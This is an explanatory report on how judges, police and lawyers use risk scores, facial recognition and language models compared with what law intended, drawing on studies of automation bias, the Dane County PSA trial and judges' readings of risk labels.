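# How Judges, Police and Lawyers Use AI Tools, Compared with What Law and Policy Intended

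## What legal AI tools are meant to do and where practice departs

The rules for AI tools give them a limited part in decisions by judges, police officers and lawyers, who often use the output differently from how the rules describe. In 2003, for example, Virginia introduced a formula for estimating the risk of reoffending into criminal sentencing, aiming to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges frequently departed from the formula's recommendations, and its influence on sentences shrank over time, according to research summarised in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of studies on AI and judicial decisions.

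A tool's intended role is the part that a law, rule or policy gives it in a decision, and the reason for giving it that part. "AI" is a loose term in this field, covering both recent language models that write whole documents and short point scales that a court clerk could add up by hand.

### Four families of tool

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, into an estimate of future misconduct. American courts use these instruments when deciding on pretrial release, sentences and parole. The resulting number or label is the risk score, and a local policy may attach a recommendation to it, such as release without money bail. The two instruments that dominate the American debate are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine factors, and COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker has published little about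 how it works.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the reasoning behind these instruments in notation. *Y* is what actually happens, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. The instrument's prediction of *Y* is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts. A judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The instrument does not use *U*, but it applies the same weights to every file. Courts normally adopt an instrument because they believe *f*(*X*) will be closer to *Y* than the judge's unaided prediction.

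Kleinberg and colleagues gave that belief some support in a 2018 study of bail. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, an algorithm's release decisions could have lowered either crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The researchers measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court. But they trained their machine-learning model for the study, and most instruments used in courtrooms are older and simpler. A separate review of six pretrial instruments found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool separates people who go on to misconduct from people who do not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

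Reformers had a further reason for wanting the scores. Defendants who cannot afford bail may sit in jail for long periods whether or not they are dangerous, and supporters hoped that a measured estimate of risk would let courts release more of them. The intended role stayed modest all the same. A 2019 guide for judges and lawyers, which HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* quotes, holds that the tools should "inform, not replace" the judge's discretion. (HRDAG, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is a research organisation whose statisticians contributed to the guide.)

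Police use similar statistics to produce forecasts and risk lists. A forecast marks the places where crime is likely in the coming hours or days. A risk list ranks people by their estimated chance of committing a crime or, in some versions, of becoming a victim of violence. Both are meant to help police send scarce patrols, or offers of help, where they will do the most good. Before stopping someone, an officer must still judge whether there are grounds for suspecting that particular person.

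Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop camera, with a database of known faces and returns the closest candidates. It can do in seconds what would take a detective weeks of searching through photographs. Police policies commonly treat a match as an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. The assumption is that an investigator will then look for evidence that does not depend on the resemblance.

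Language models, the newest of the four families, produce text by predicting likely next words. Lawyers use them for briefs, some judges and their staff for drafts of orders, and police officers for reports. These users hope to save time, but a model can produce hallucinated citations, which are references to invented cases, quotations or holdings that read as fluently as real ones. Whoever signs the document is therefore responsible for checking it first.

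All of these justifications rely on the same safeguard, a person who understands the output and remains free to reject it. A judge can supply the *U* that the formula lacks, a detective can check an alibi, and a lawyer can look up the case. Some statutes make this human oversight a legal duty.

### From written purpose to signed record

In a bail hearing, several steps separate the legal rule from the result. A statute or court rule directs judges to consider the risk that a defendant will not return to court. A risk assessment tool then estimates that risk, say as a 35% chance of a missed hearing. Before the judge sees a label, somebody has to decide whether 35% counts as "high", and no statistic can settle that. A lower cutoff identifies more of the people who would miss court, but it also labels more people who would have returned as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice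 of cutoff as normative, and HRDAG likewise describes the risk categories as policy decisions.

The judge then reads the tool's output and makes a decision, which may take into account more than risk. At sentencing, for instance, judges also weigh retribution and deterrence. The last step is a signed record, which may be an order, a report or a court filing. Later readers, including appeal judges, tend to take the signature to mean that a person has considered the matter.

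Practice can depart from what was intended at any of these steps. Repurposing is using a tool for a decision other than the one it was built or approved for, as when a court uses a score that predicts missed hearings to set the length of a sentence. Misreading is misunderstanding what the output means. For example, a judge may take "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" when the label applies to anyone with at least a 35% chance of reoffending.

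Other departures occur when the user makes the decision. Disregard means giving the output no weight. Selective adherence means following a tool only when it confirms what the user already thinks. This can look like careful judgement, since the user sometimes agrees with the tool and sometimes doesn't. Over-reliance means following an output that is wrong, or insufficient under the rules, when a proper check would have led to a different decision, as when a detective arrests the wrong man on a face match alone. The unchecked signature occurs at the record stage, when a lawyer, judge or officer adopts a machine's draft without verifying its contents.

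The freedom to override a tool, or decide against its recommendation, is the safeguard. A judge who overrides for a good reason is doing what the rules intend, so an override should not be counted among these departures. Agreement with a tool does not prove that it influenced the decision, because a judge who would have released the defendant anyway can match the recommendation without relying on it. Researchers therefore have to distinguish the agreement rate from reliance.

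Researchers disagree about how often each departure occurs, at least for risk scores. HRDAG writes that judges often over-rely on scores, especially under time pressure, but cites no study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the experiments and court data and found frequent overrides, little sign of over-reliance and, at most, modest effects on decisions. Their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few instruments. Still, on that evidence, the better-documented problem is that judges make little use of risk scores.

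### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for other evidence. They call the opposite tendency "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use an algorithm even where it predicts better than a person. Research on both began in fields other than law.

The founding experiments on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

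Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors. Commission errors, in which a person follows a false instruction, were more common. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of six false instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was false. Blind faith does not explain these errors, because the students on average underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

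A second experiment in the same report tested remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify each made no reliable difference to commission errors. Students who were taught about automation bias did better, following an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The result is awkward for courts and police forces because a rule that users must verify the output is the easiest safeguard to write, but such a rule achieved little here.

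Professional pilots were no more immune. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and on a questionnaire afterwards the pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one.

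The results of the cockpit study may not apply to judges, who work under very different conditions. The students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge and could check it against a perfectly accurate instrument. A judge usually has more time but no comparable source that is always right.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who had to choose between a statistical forecast and a human one. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

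This aversion may develop easily in courts. Judges can learn that a defendant released on a low risk score committed a new crime, but they never learn whether a defendant jailed on a high score would have done so. If judges react to errors as the participants did, they would probably lose faith first in recommendations to release, which reformers cared about most. This is conjecture, since the participants were not judges.

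### Older explanations of the gap

Psychology deals with how an individual uses a tool on a screen. Legal scholars and sociologists had noticed long before that whole institutions depart from their own rules, and three of their ideas help explain what happens to a new tool.

The American jurist Roscoe Pound's 1910 essay "Law in Books and Law in Action", translated into French as *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, begins with an episode from *Huckleberry Finn*. Tom Sawyer insists on digging a prisoner out with knives because that is how it is done in books. After hours of blistering work, he throws his knife away, asks for a knife, and accepts a pickaxe. Pound argues that lawyers similarly keep the wording of a rule while quietly changing the practice. The essay's most serious example is police questioning. Textbooks of the day said the law protected prisoners from interrogation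 before trial, but officers routinely subjected suspects to the "third degree", a harsh and sometimes brutal interrogation. Only rich suspects with lawyers received the protection the textbooks described.

Pound blamed the gap between law and practice on outdated legal thinking, rigid legislation and a slow, expensive system for applying the law. Yet the essay does not treat every gap as a fault. Courts sometimes bent a property rule because applying it would have been plainly unjust, and juries softened laws that their communities found too harsh. Similarly, when a judge ignores a risk score, the departure from intended use may be an improvement.

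While Pound looked mainly at doctrine and courts, the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied how public employees do their daily work. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal constantly with citizens, work with considerable independence and can deeply affect people's lives. Police officers, teachers and lower court judges are the main examples. They have too little time and information, they face threats or challenges to their authority, and the public expects contradictory things of them, such as equal treatment and individual attention. They cope through simplifications and routines. Lower court judges in big cities, with tens of thousands of cases a year, set bail and passed sentence without knowing the defendant's background. Juvenile court judges had in effect handed their decisions to the police and probation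 officers whose "undigested reports" they acted on.

A risk score or a finished draft is this kind of shortcut, which suggests that officials with heavy workloads will rely on it too much. They could also use it as an excuse. Lipsky describes officials who deny having a choice by pointing to the rules, and they could point to a risk score in the same way. But the theory explains equally well why officials might ignore these tools, because a busy official who already has a routine has little need for another. Studies in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review suggest that judges had such routines for bail long before the current tools. One study from 1975 found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

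The third idea concerns organisations rather than individual officials. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from its day-to-day work. Organisations often adopt a structure because courts, funders and the public regard it as proper and modern, whether or not it makes the work better. Technology is one of their examples, since using the accepted technique shows that an organisation is acting responsibly and helps protect it from charges of negligence. When the formal rules get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper to satisfy outsiders while staff do the job as they see fit. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

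Decoupling does not require dishonesty. Managers and outsiders assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and they avoid inspections that might show otherwise. A police force could therefore adopt a careful policy on face matches, or a court could require judges to consider the risk score, without ever finding out whether anyone complies. Meyer and Rowan observed that such organisations tend to drop or hide data on their own performance, as hospitals of the time tried to ignore their cure rates. A court that keeps no record of when or why its judges depart from a score is in a similar position.

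## How reliance on a tool is measured

A court that recorded every risk score and every decision that departed from one could publish an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation. But that rate alone would not show how much the judges had relied on the tool.

### Agreement and reliance

In an invented example of 1,000 bail cases, a tool recommends release for 800 defendants and detention for 200. Judges who do not see the recommendations release 760 of the 800 and detain 90 of the 200. Their decisions match the tool's in 850 cases, an agreement rate of 85%, although the tool had no influence on them. Judges who do see the recommendations release 770 of the 800 and detain 110 of the 200, which raises the agreement rate to 88%. The tool increased agreement by only three percentage points, so it would be misleading to report that judges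 follow it 88% of the time.

Much of the agreement arises because release is common. A judge who released all 1,000 defendants without reading their files would agree with the tool 80% of the time. The disagreements are a more useful starting point. Judges departed from the recommendation in 150 cases when they could not see it and in 120 when they could, so seeing it reduced disagreements by a fifth.

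Even the fall in disagreements is a net figure. If the recommendation brought 50 decisions into line and pushed 20 others out of line, disagreements would still fall by 30. Agreement can also rise without more people being released. The judges in the example detain 130 people without the tool and 140 with it.

### Over-reliance and the tool's mistakes

A three-point rise in agreement could be good or bad. To find over-reliance, a researcher has to separate the cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong. Suppose that 80 of the 200 defendants whom the tool would detain would have missed court or committed a crime if released, and the other 120 would have done neither. The table shows two ways the judges could have reached their 110 detentions.

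| | Detained, tool right (of 80) | Detained, tool wrong (of 120) | Total detained (of 200) | Agreement in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the tool | 50 | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| Judges with the tool, helpful version | 68 | 42 | 110 | 88% |
| Judges with the tool, harmful version | 52 | 58 | 110 | 88% |

The agreement rate is the same in both versions. In the helpful version, nearly all the extra detentions are of people who would have missed court or offended, while in the harmful version nearly all are of people who would have caused no trouble. The second pattern indicates over-reliance, because judges without the tool detained 18 fewer of these harmless people and so could make the right decision in those cases on their own.

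The cockpit experiments on automation bias could count such errors because the experimenters had planted the false instructions themselves. Courts have no comparable record of which of a tool's outputs are wrong.

### Unseen outcomes and multiple aims

Whether a recommendation to detain was right depends on what the defendant would have done if released, which nobody can observe once a judge jails the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". In the harmful version above, the court's files would show 110 detentions but not which 58 were mistakes.

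Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may know things about a defendant that the data do not include. Jailed defendants therefore might not have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. For example, a judge may see two men of the same age with the same charge and record, jail the one who says he has no intention of coming back to court, and release the other, who returns. If a researcher assumes that the jailed man would also have returned, a sensible detention looks like an error.

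Even if researchers knew every outcome, they could not be sure that a judge had predicted badly, because judges may have aims other than prediction. A sentencing judge can think a man unlikely to reoffend and still imprison him to punish a serious offence. Researchers who leave out that aim will count the sentence as a bad forecast. This is called the omitted payoff problem.

Bail is easier to study than sentencing in this respect. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues used for their 2018 bail study, judges could legally consider only the risks of flight and rearrest. But two judges who agree about a defendant's risk can still disagree about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one. A strict judge's extra detentions may reflect that preference rather than poor forecasting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024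 with looser assumptions about what judges want, and still estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

### What each kind of study can establish

A randomised trial is the clearest way to measure reliance on a tool. Researchers randomly select the cases in which the judge sees the tool's score, so the cases with and without the score are alike on average, even in facts that nobody recorded. If decisions in the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, showing the score must have caused the difference. But trials in courts are rare, each covers one tool in one place, and an average can hide opposite reactions among judges.

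Before-and-after studies compare a court's decisions before and after it adopts a tool. They capture the whole reform, including training and new paperwork, sometimes over many years. Their weakness is that other changes, such as a new prosecutor, a change in bail law or a rise in crime, may happen at the same time. In a 2019 meta-analysis summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies from a field in which before-and-after comparisons are typical. Adopting a tool was associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85).

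Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower the share of defendants a court jails from 50% to about 39%. The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution. Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of them as at serious risk of bias and the evidence overall as weak.

Researchers cannot see what jailed defendants would have done if released, but comparing randomly assigned judges helps them estimate it. Many courts assign cases to judges by chance, and some judges are stricter than others. Lenient judges therefore release some defendants of a kind that strict judges would have jailed, and researchers can observe what those defendants do. Kleinberg and colleagues used this method, but they had to try a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Researchers can use the method to test whether judges' decisions,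 including overrides of a bail recommendation, turn out better or worse than the tool's. However, they cannot use it to learn what judges would have decided without the tool's score if every judge in the court sees that score.

In a vignette experiment, people read short case descriptions, some with a score attached and some without. Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by using old cases whose outcomes they know, or by attaching a wrong score on purpose. Effects in the laboratory have been modest. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found in 2019 that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen the same year, people given algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. Participants are often lay people recruited online, who read a few selected facts and whose decisions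 don't affect real defendants. Judges have to pick the relevant facts out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

Ethnographers watch people work in courtrooms and offices and interview them. They can discover that a judge never takes the score sheet out of the folder, or that staff adjust an answer to get the score they want. This can explain why a tool has an effect or fails to have one. But fieldwork in a few courts cannot establish how common these practices are elsewhere, or what a judge would have decided without the score. Some people also behave differently when a researcher is in the room.

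### The trial of the Public Safety Assessment

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings tested the PSA, the nine-factor points scale, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

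The printout gave the arrestee's age and criminal history, scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, and an overall recommendation. The trial therefore tested the scores and a summary of the criminal record together, and cannot show the effect of either alone. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the arrestee's job, family or past.

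The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases a person on a signed promise to return. This choice did not always determine who stayed in jail. Some people paid their bail and left, while others with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority, such as immigration, wanted them held.

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests. The counts in the table come from a preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

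| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond where the PSA recommended one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bonds in all cases | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations they saw, but the rate calculated from the counts is 75.5%. Seeing the printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The number of signature bonds was the same with and without the printout, so the PSA apparently changed who had to post cash bail more than how many people had to.

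In the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether those changes improved decisions by counting two kinds of error. A missed risk occurs when a judge releases someone on a signature bond and that person commits a new crime. Unnecessary cash bail occurs when a judge requires bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Researchers can observe the first error but not the second.

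Randomisation offers a way round the missing information. Let *p* be the share of arrestees who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *p*, but chance assignment makes it the same, on average, in both groups. Let *c* be the share of all cases in which the judge granted a signature bond and the person did stay out of trouble, which is on record. The rate of unnecessary cash bail is then *p* − *c*. With subscript 1 for cases with the PSA and 0 for cases without it, the change that the PSA caused is

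(*p* − *c*₁) − (*p* − *c*₀) = *c*₀ − *c*₁.

The unknown *p* drops out. Researchers can therefore measure how much the PSA changed the error rate without knowing what the error rate was.

Imai and colleagues' preliminary counts show how this works for new crimes. Without the PSA, 494 of 943 arrestees (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Missed risks fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Together the errors fell by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance. In their fuller analysis of slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or by race or gender. In their preprint, they found the same for missed court dates and violent crime.

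A finding of no significant change does not rule out a real change. A simple comparison of the preliminary counts has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, although the published method, which adjusts for arrestees' characteristics, may narrow it somewhat. The PSA changed agreement by less than six points, so the trial might not have detected an effect on the quality of decisions even if nearly all the changed decisions had been improvements, or nearly all mistakes. The trial is good evidence that the judge relied on the PSA a little, but much weaker evidence on whether that reliance was wise.

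Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been followed in every case. No group in the trial worked that way, but staff had calculated a recommendation for every case. The researchers could see what followed when the judge granted a signature bond, but not what would have followed if the judge had granted one instead of imposing cash bail. For cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, they therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that the data allowed. Even in the best case, following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge deciding alone. The two approaches generally did not differ significantly in missed risks.

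Whether the judge or the PSA did better overall depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the judge did better if one unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.78 times the harm of one missed risk. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The PSA did not do better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They got a similar result for Llama 3, an open language model that they prompted with the same facts. It was also harsher than the judge.

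The comparison partly reflects how strict the PSA and the judge each were. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25%. The PSA's scores are turned into a recommendation by a fixed formula that accounts for local resources and the county's tolerance for misconduct. If the county had set looser cutoffs, the same predictions would have led to more lenient recommendations. The result therefore does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a different algorithm and chose their own cutoffs.

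The trial's analyses use interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases, which limits what they can show. Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarised a final report on the trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), but the 2025 article still uses the interim data. The same judge also decided cases with and without the printout, and could have learned the PSA's logic from the first group and applied it to the second, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller. Imai and colleagues found no sign that printouts on one hearing day affected decisions on the next, though they cautioned that their test might detect only a fairly large effect. They also saw hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women, whether or not they were likely to offend or miss court, and stricter towards men who were likely to commit a violent crime if given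 a signature bond. The team estimated those likelihoods with a statistical model built for the study. Only 400 of the arrestees were women, and the researchers treat the pattern as suggestive.

### The review of the wider evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely heavily on this trial when they conclude that risk scores have had modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They describe the trial as reasonably powered and take its result to mean that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That is a fair description of how many decisions changed, but the trial's wide margin of error makes the conclusion about over-reliance less secure. They also cite frequent overrides and the shrinking influence of Virginia's sentencing formula. Overrides show that judges do not defer to a tool automatically, but a judge who rejects a quarter of its recommendations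 could still be accepting the wrong ones among the rest.

The two reviewers acknowledge that their selection of studies may be skewed, because they used targeted searches, followed citations and drew on what they already knew instead of searching the literature exhaustively. They looked mainly at studies in English from 2010 to 2025. They note that the evidence is narrow and mostly American, and that too few studies follow judges over time. They also cannot say whether the effects are small because of the particular instruments studied, or whether more advanced models would change decisions more. They left out research mainly about other legal uses of AI, including document generation, so their conclusion on over-reliance applies to judges using risk scores and not to lawyers using machine-written briefs.

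## How judges read risk scores

A judge has to interpret a risk score before deciding whether to follow it. A defendant's estimated chance of arrest is usually converted into a point on a short scale, then a word or a colour, then a recommended action, so judges seldom see the probability itself. Each conversion makes the result quicker to read but drops information.

### From probability to recommendation

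The PSA, the points scale tested in the Dane County trial, gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for "new criminal activity". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) defines new criminal activity as an arrest while on pretrial release, so a high score for it is partly a forecast of what the police will do.

Judges see a PSA score for new criminal activity, but not the percentage of people with that score who were arrested or charged again. In the data behind the PSA, police rearrested 55% of the people with the highest score, a 6, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, only 24% of released defendants with that score faced new charges in 2017 and 2018.

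A grid then turns each pair of scores into a recommendation, coloured from green (mildest) to red (strictest). Yacoby, Green and colleagues reproduce New Jersey's 2018 version in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?* That grid recommends "no release" for anyone with the top score for missing court, and extra instructions recommend the same for anyone charged with murder, whatever their scores. A judge who reads only the recommendation cannot tell whether the person is likely to miss court or faces a serious charge.

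Local officials fill in the grid that matches risk scores to recommendations, so two counties can make different recommendations for the same score. Skog and Lacoe report in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped write that city's grid.

Labels such as "low" and "high" also hide differences between the people who share them. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) checked COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, for people on probation. The share rearrested rose from 9.1% at a score of 1 to 64.1% at a score of 10. When the ten scores were merged into three labels, the rates were 16.9% for low risk, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high, and the "low" label can cover both someone with a 9% risk and someone with twice that risk.

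### Cutoffs and ranks

A single point can change a person's risk label. The Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, which covers a tool for federal prisoners, classes a man with 54 points as at medium risk of reoffending and a man with 55 as at high risk. For women, high risk starts at 53.

A little algebra shows why a cutoff is a policy choice. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released. Let *A* be the harm of releasing someone who does, and *B* the harm of jailing someone who would not have. If these are the only harms that count, jail does less expected harm than release when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

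*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the two harms are equal, the cutoff is 50%. If the violent crime is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 10%. Arrest data can help estimate *p*, but not how bad one harm is compared with the other. Officials who tie detention to a "high risk" label have chosen a ratio between the two harms, even if they never discussed it.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are ranks, not probabilities. A score of 8 places a person in the eighth tenth of a comparison group, counting from the lowest risk. Brenne's *Meaning and Treatment Implications of COMPA Core Scales* explains that scores of 8 and above count as high risk because they fall in the top third of the distribution, and advises each agency to find its own "comfort levels". A person with a high score is not necessarily likely to reoffend, because a tenth of the comparison group would score 10 even if hardly anyone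 in it reoffended.

The rank also depends on the comparison group, because the same answers would earn a lower rank among people with worse records. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, lets each agency choose a group made up of people under community supervision, jail inmates, prison inmates or a mixture of all three. Wisconsin's corrections department had used the mixed group for both prison and community cases when a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, set out to choose the best group for future use. One of the warnings required by *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, is about the comparison group.

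### What a violence flag means

Flags for rare events are especially easy to misread. Suppose police arrest 300 of 10,000 released defendants (3%) for a violent offence before trial. A tool had flagged 1,000 of the defendants for violence, including 150 of those 300. Police do not arrest the other 850 flagged defendants for a violent offence before trial.

| | Arrested for violence | Not arrested for violence | Total |
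|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,850 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Police arrest 15% of flagged defendants for violence, compared with 1.7% of unflagged defendants, so the flag is informative. A trainer could truthfully tell judges that flagged defendants are nine times as likely to be arrested for violence, and a defence lawyer would also be right to reply that most of them are not arrested for violence.

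The 15% figure is low because few defendants are arrested for violence. The tool wrongly flags fewer than 9% of the 9,700 who are not, but these wrong flags still outnumber the 150 correct ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The tool is correct for 90% of defendants, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 97%. If a court jailed everyone the tool flagged, it would hold between five and six people who would not have been arrested for violence for each person who would have been.

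The Appeal collected figures on defendants whom courts released despite a flag for high risk of violence, and their rates of new violent charges or arrests varied widely by place. In Cook County, about 1% faced new violent charges, compared with 0.5% of people without the flag. The rate of violent rearrest was 3% in Kentucky, based on data from 2013 and 2014, and 14% in New Jersey in 2018. These rates leave out the defendants whom judges kept in jail, who may have been more dangerous. New Jersey released 96% of defendants and Kentucky 69%, which may explain part of the difference between the two states.

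According to Kentucky's training materials, flagged people were 17 times more likely to commit violence. A spokesperson called the figure a mistake when The Appeal asked about it. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson suggests judging such figures by whether the same risk would justify locking up a person who faces no charge. If a 3% risk of violence would not, she argues, it should not justify locking up a defendant either.

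### What readers take "high risk" to mean

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) asked 309 people who work in American juvenile courts to turn risk labels into percentages. About 15% were judges or magistrates, and most of the others were probation officers. The table gives the judges' and magistrates' average answers for an unspecified young person.

| Label | Chance of another crime | Chance of a violent crime |
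|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 8% |
| Moderate | 33% | 19% |
| High | 56% | 38% |
| Very high | 70% | 50% |

Probation staff gave higher estimates for violence at every level. A judge who read a violence flag as these judges read "high" would put the risk at 38%, more than twice the rate in the invented example and far above the rates in Cook County and Kentucky. The comparison is rough because the survey concerned young people and set no time limit on the violent crime, whereas a defendant may await trial for only a few months. Some violent crimes also never lead to an arrest.

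The spread of the answers is more troubling than the averages. The participants also read about a 15-year-old boy, arrested for the first time for simple assault, whose risk label the researchers varied at random. Participants' estimates of his chance of committing another crime ranged from 0% to 50% when the label was "low" and from 0% to more than 80% when it was "high". In a 2026 report on the PSA, Multnomah County, Oregon, lists more consistent decisions as a purpose of pretrial tools. A label can do little for consistency if readers interpret it so differently.

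Some participants also seemed unsure what their own tools reported. Of the 33 who said their local risk reports included a percentage, 18 worked in states whose tools do not give percentages.

It is less clear whether these misreadings changed decisions. McPhee and colleagues found no significant relationship between the boy's risk label and how likely participants said they were to send him to a residential facility after he failed a drug test. Participants who estimated his risk ten points higher rated that likelihood about two points higher. But the researchers had randomised the label, not the estimate, so participants who were generally more severe may have given higher answers to both questions.

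Printing a percentage beside the label might help. *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes an experiment in which 155 former jurors predicted the most violence when they received a label such as "medium risk", or a list of needed treatments, without an actual reoffending rate. In a 2014 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, 211 prospective jurors rated a sexual offender's risk differently depending on whether the report gave a category, a comparison with other offenders or an estimated rate. But a court would need local data to print an accurate percentage, and the lead researcher on the Kentucky figures told The Appeal that many places do not collect enough.

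### Judges and counterfactual explanations

Another proposed remedy is to show judges what drives a recommendation. A counterfactual explanation does this by identifying the smallest change to a defendant's recorded facts that would change the recommendation. For example, it might show that with one fewer missed hearing on the record, the recommendation would drop from close supervision to a monthly phone call. A judge who learned that a single old missed hearing accounted for a strict recommendation might ask about that hearing or trust the recommendation less.

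In 2022, Yacoby and colleagues tested how eight sitting US state judges, all from districts that used the PSA, responded to counterfactuals. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding on invented defendants modelled on real cases from Iowa. They first decided with the charge, the record and the PSA's output in front of them. They then saw the counterfactuals and could revise their decision.

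All eight judges at first mistook the counterfactuals, which were hypothetical changes that would alter the recommendation, for facts about the defendant. Several wanted to know what the hypothetical pending charge was. Others were confused because one box listed changes that would make the recommendation stricter and another listed changes that would make it more lenient, and both could not be true of the same defendant. A judge who made this mistake in court might jail someone over a conviction that never happened. Once the researchers had explained the counterfactuals, the judges disregarded them and kept to their original decisions.

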